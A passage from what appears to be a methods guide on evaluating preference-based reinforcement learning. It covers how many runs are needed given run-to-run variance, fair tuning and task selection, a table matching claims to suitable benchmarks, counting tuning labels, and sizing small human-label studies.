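runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of 10 points, this gives 4 runs if $\sigma = 5$ and 63 if $\sigma = 20$. (For very small numbers of runs, the formula is slightly too optimistic.) In An and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation for PT with IQL ranged from 0.4 to almost 40, so five runs were plenty on some tasks and far too few on others.

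More runs don't correct for unequal tuning or a favourable choice of tasks. To reduce both problems, researchers can tune every method on one group of tasks, using the same number of trials for each, then fix the settings and compare the methods on tasks they have not used before. They should choose these tasks before seeing any results and report the results on all of them, including those where their own method does badly.

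### Matching tests to claims

No benchmark suits every claim about a method. The table lists tests for five common ones.

| Claim | Where to test it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Regret stays within a proven bound | Random MDPs and RiverSwim, adjusted to satisfy the theorem's assumptions | Exact regret as the number of steps and states grows |
| The method tolerates wrong labels | Control tasks with random errors and with errors that depend on the behaviour shown | Its order relative to a method without a filter, for each type of error |
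| It needs fewer labels | Control tasks on which worthless rewards fail | Scores at several label budgets, against random questions |
| It improves a language model's replies | Prompts from the intended use, with a judge that supplied no training labels | The starting model, DPO and PPO, with equal effort spent on tuning |
| It works with people | Human labels, with people also judging the finished agents | Several methods, including one that did badly in simulation |

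Random MDPs are suitable for testing claims about regret, but not claims that a method needs fewer preference labels. One of the main ways to save labels is to generalise between similar states, which random MDPs don't allow. Simulated robots are suitable for testing claims about saving labels, but not claims about regret.

When a method is claimed to save labels, its label count should include every label used for tuning. Suppose one method reaches a target with 500 labels after a search over 20 settings, and another needs 1,000 labels with its default settings. If each setting takes a full run, the first method uses 10,000 labels in total. Anyone training a single agent would need fewer labels with the second method, although it would rank lower in a standard benchmark table.

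A test with people can be small if simulation has already ruled out the methods that clearly fail. With 500 labels per run at five seconds each, three methods with five runs each take about 10 hours of labelling. A test of this size is enough to detect large differences between methods when runs vary little. At least one of the three should be a method that the simulator ranked low, so that the test also checks the simulator.
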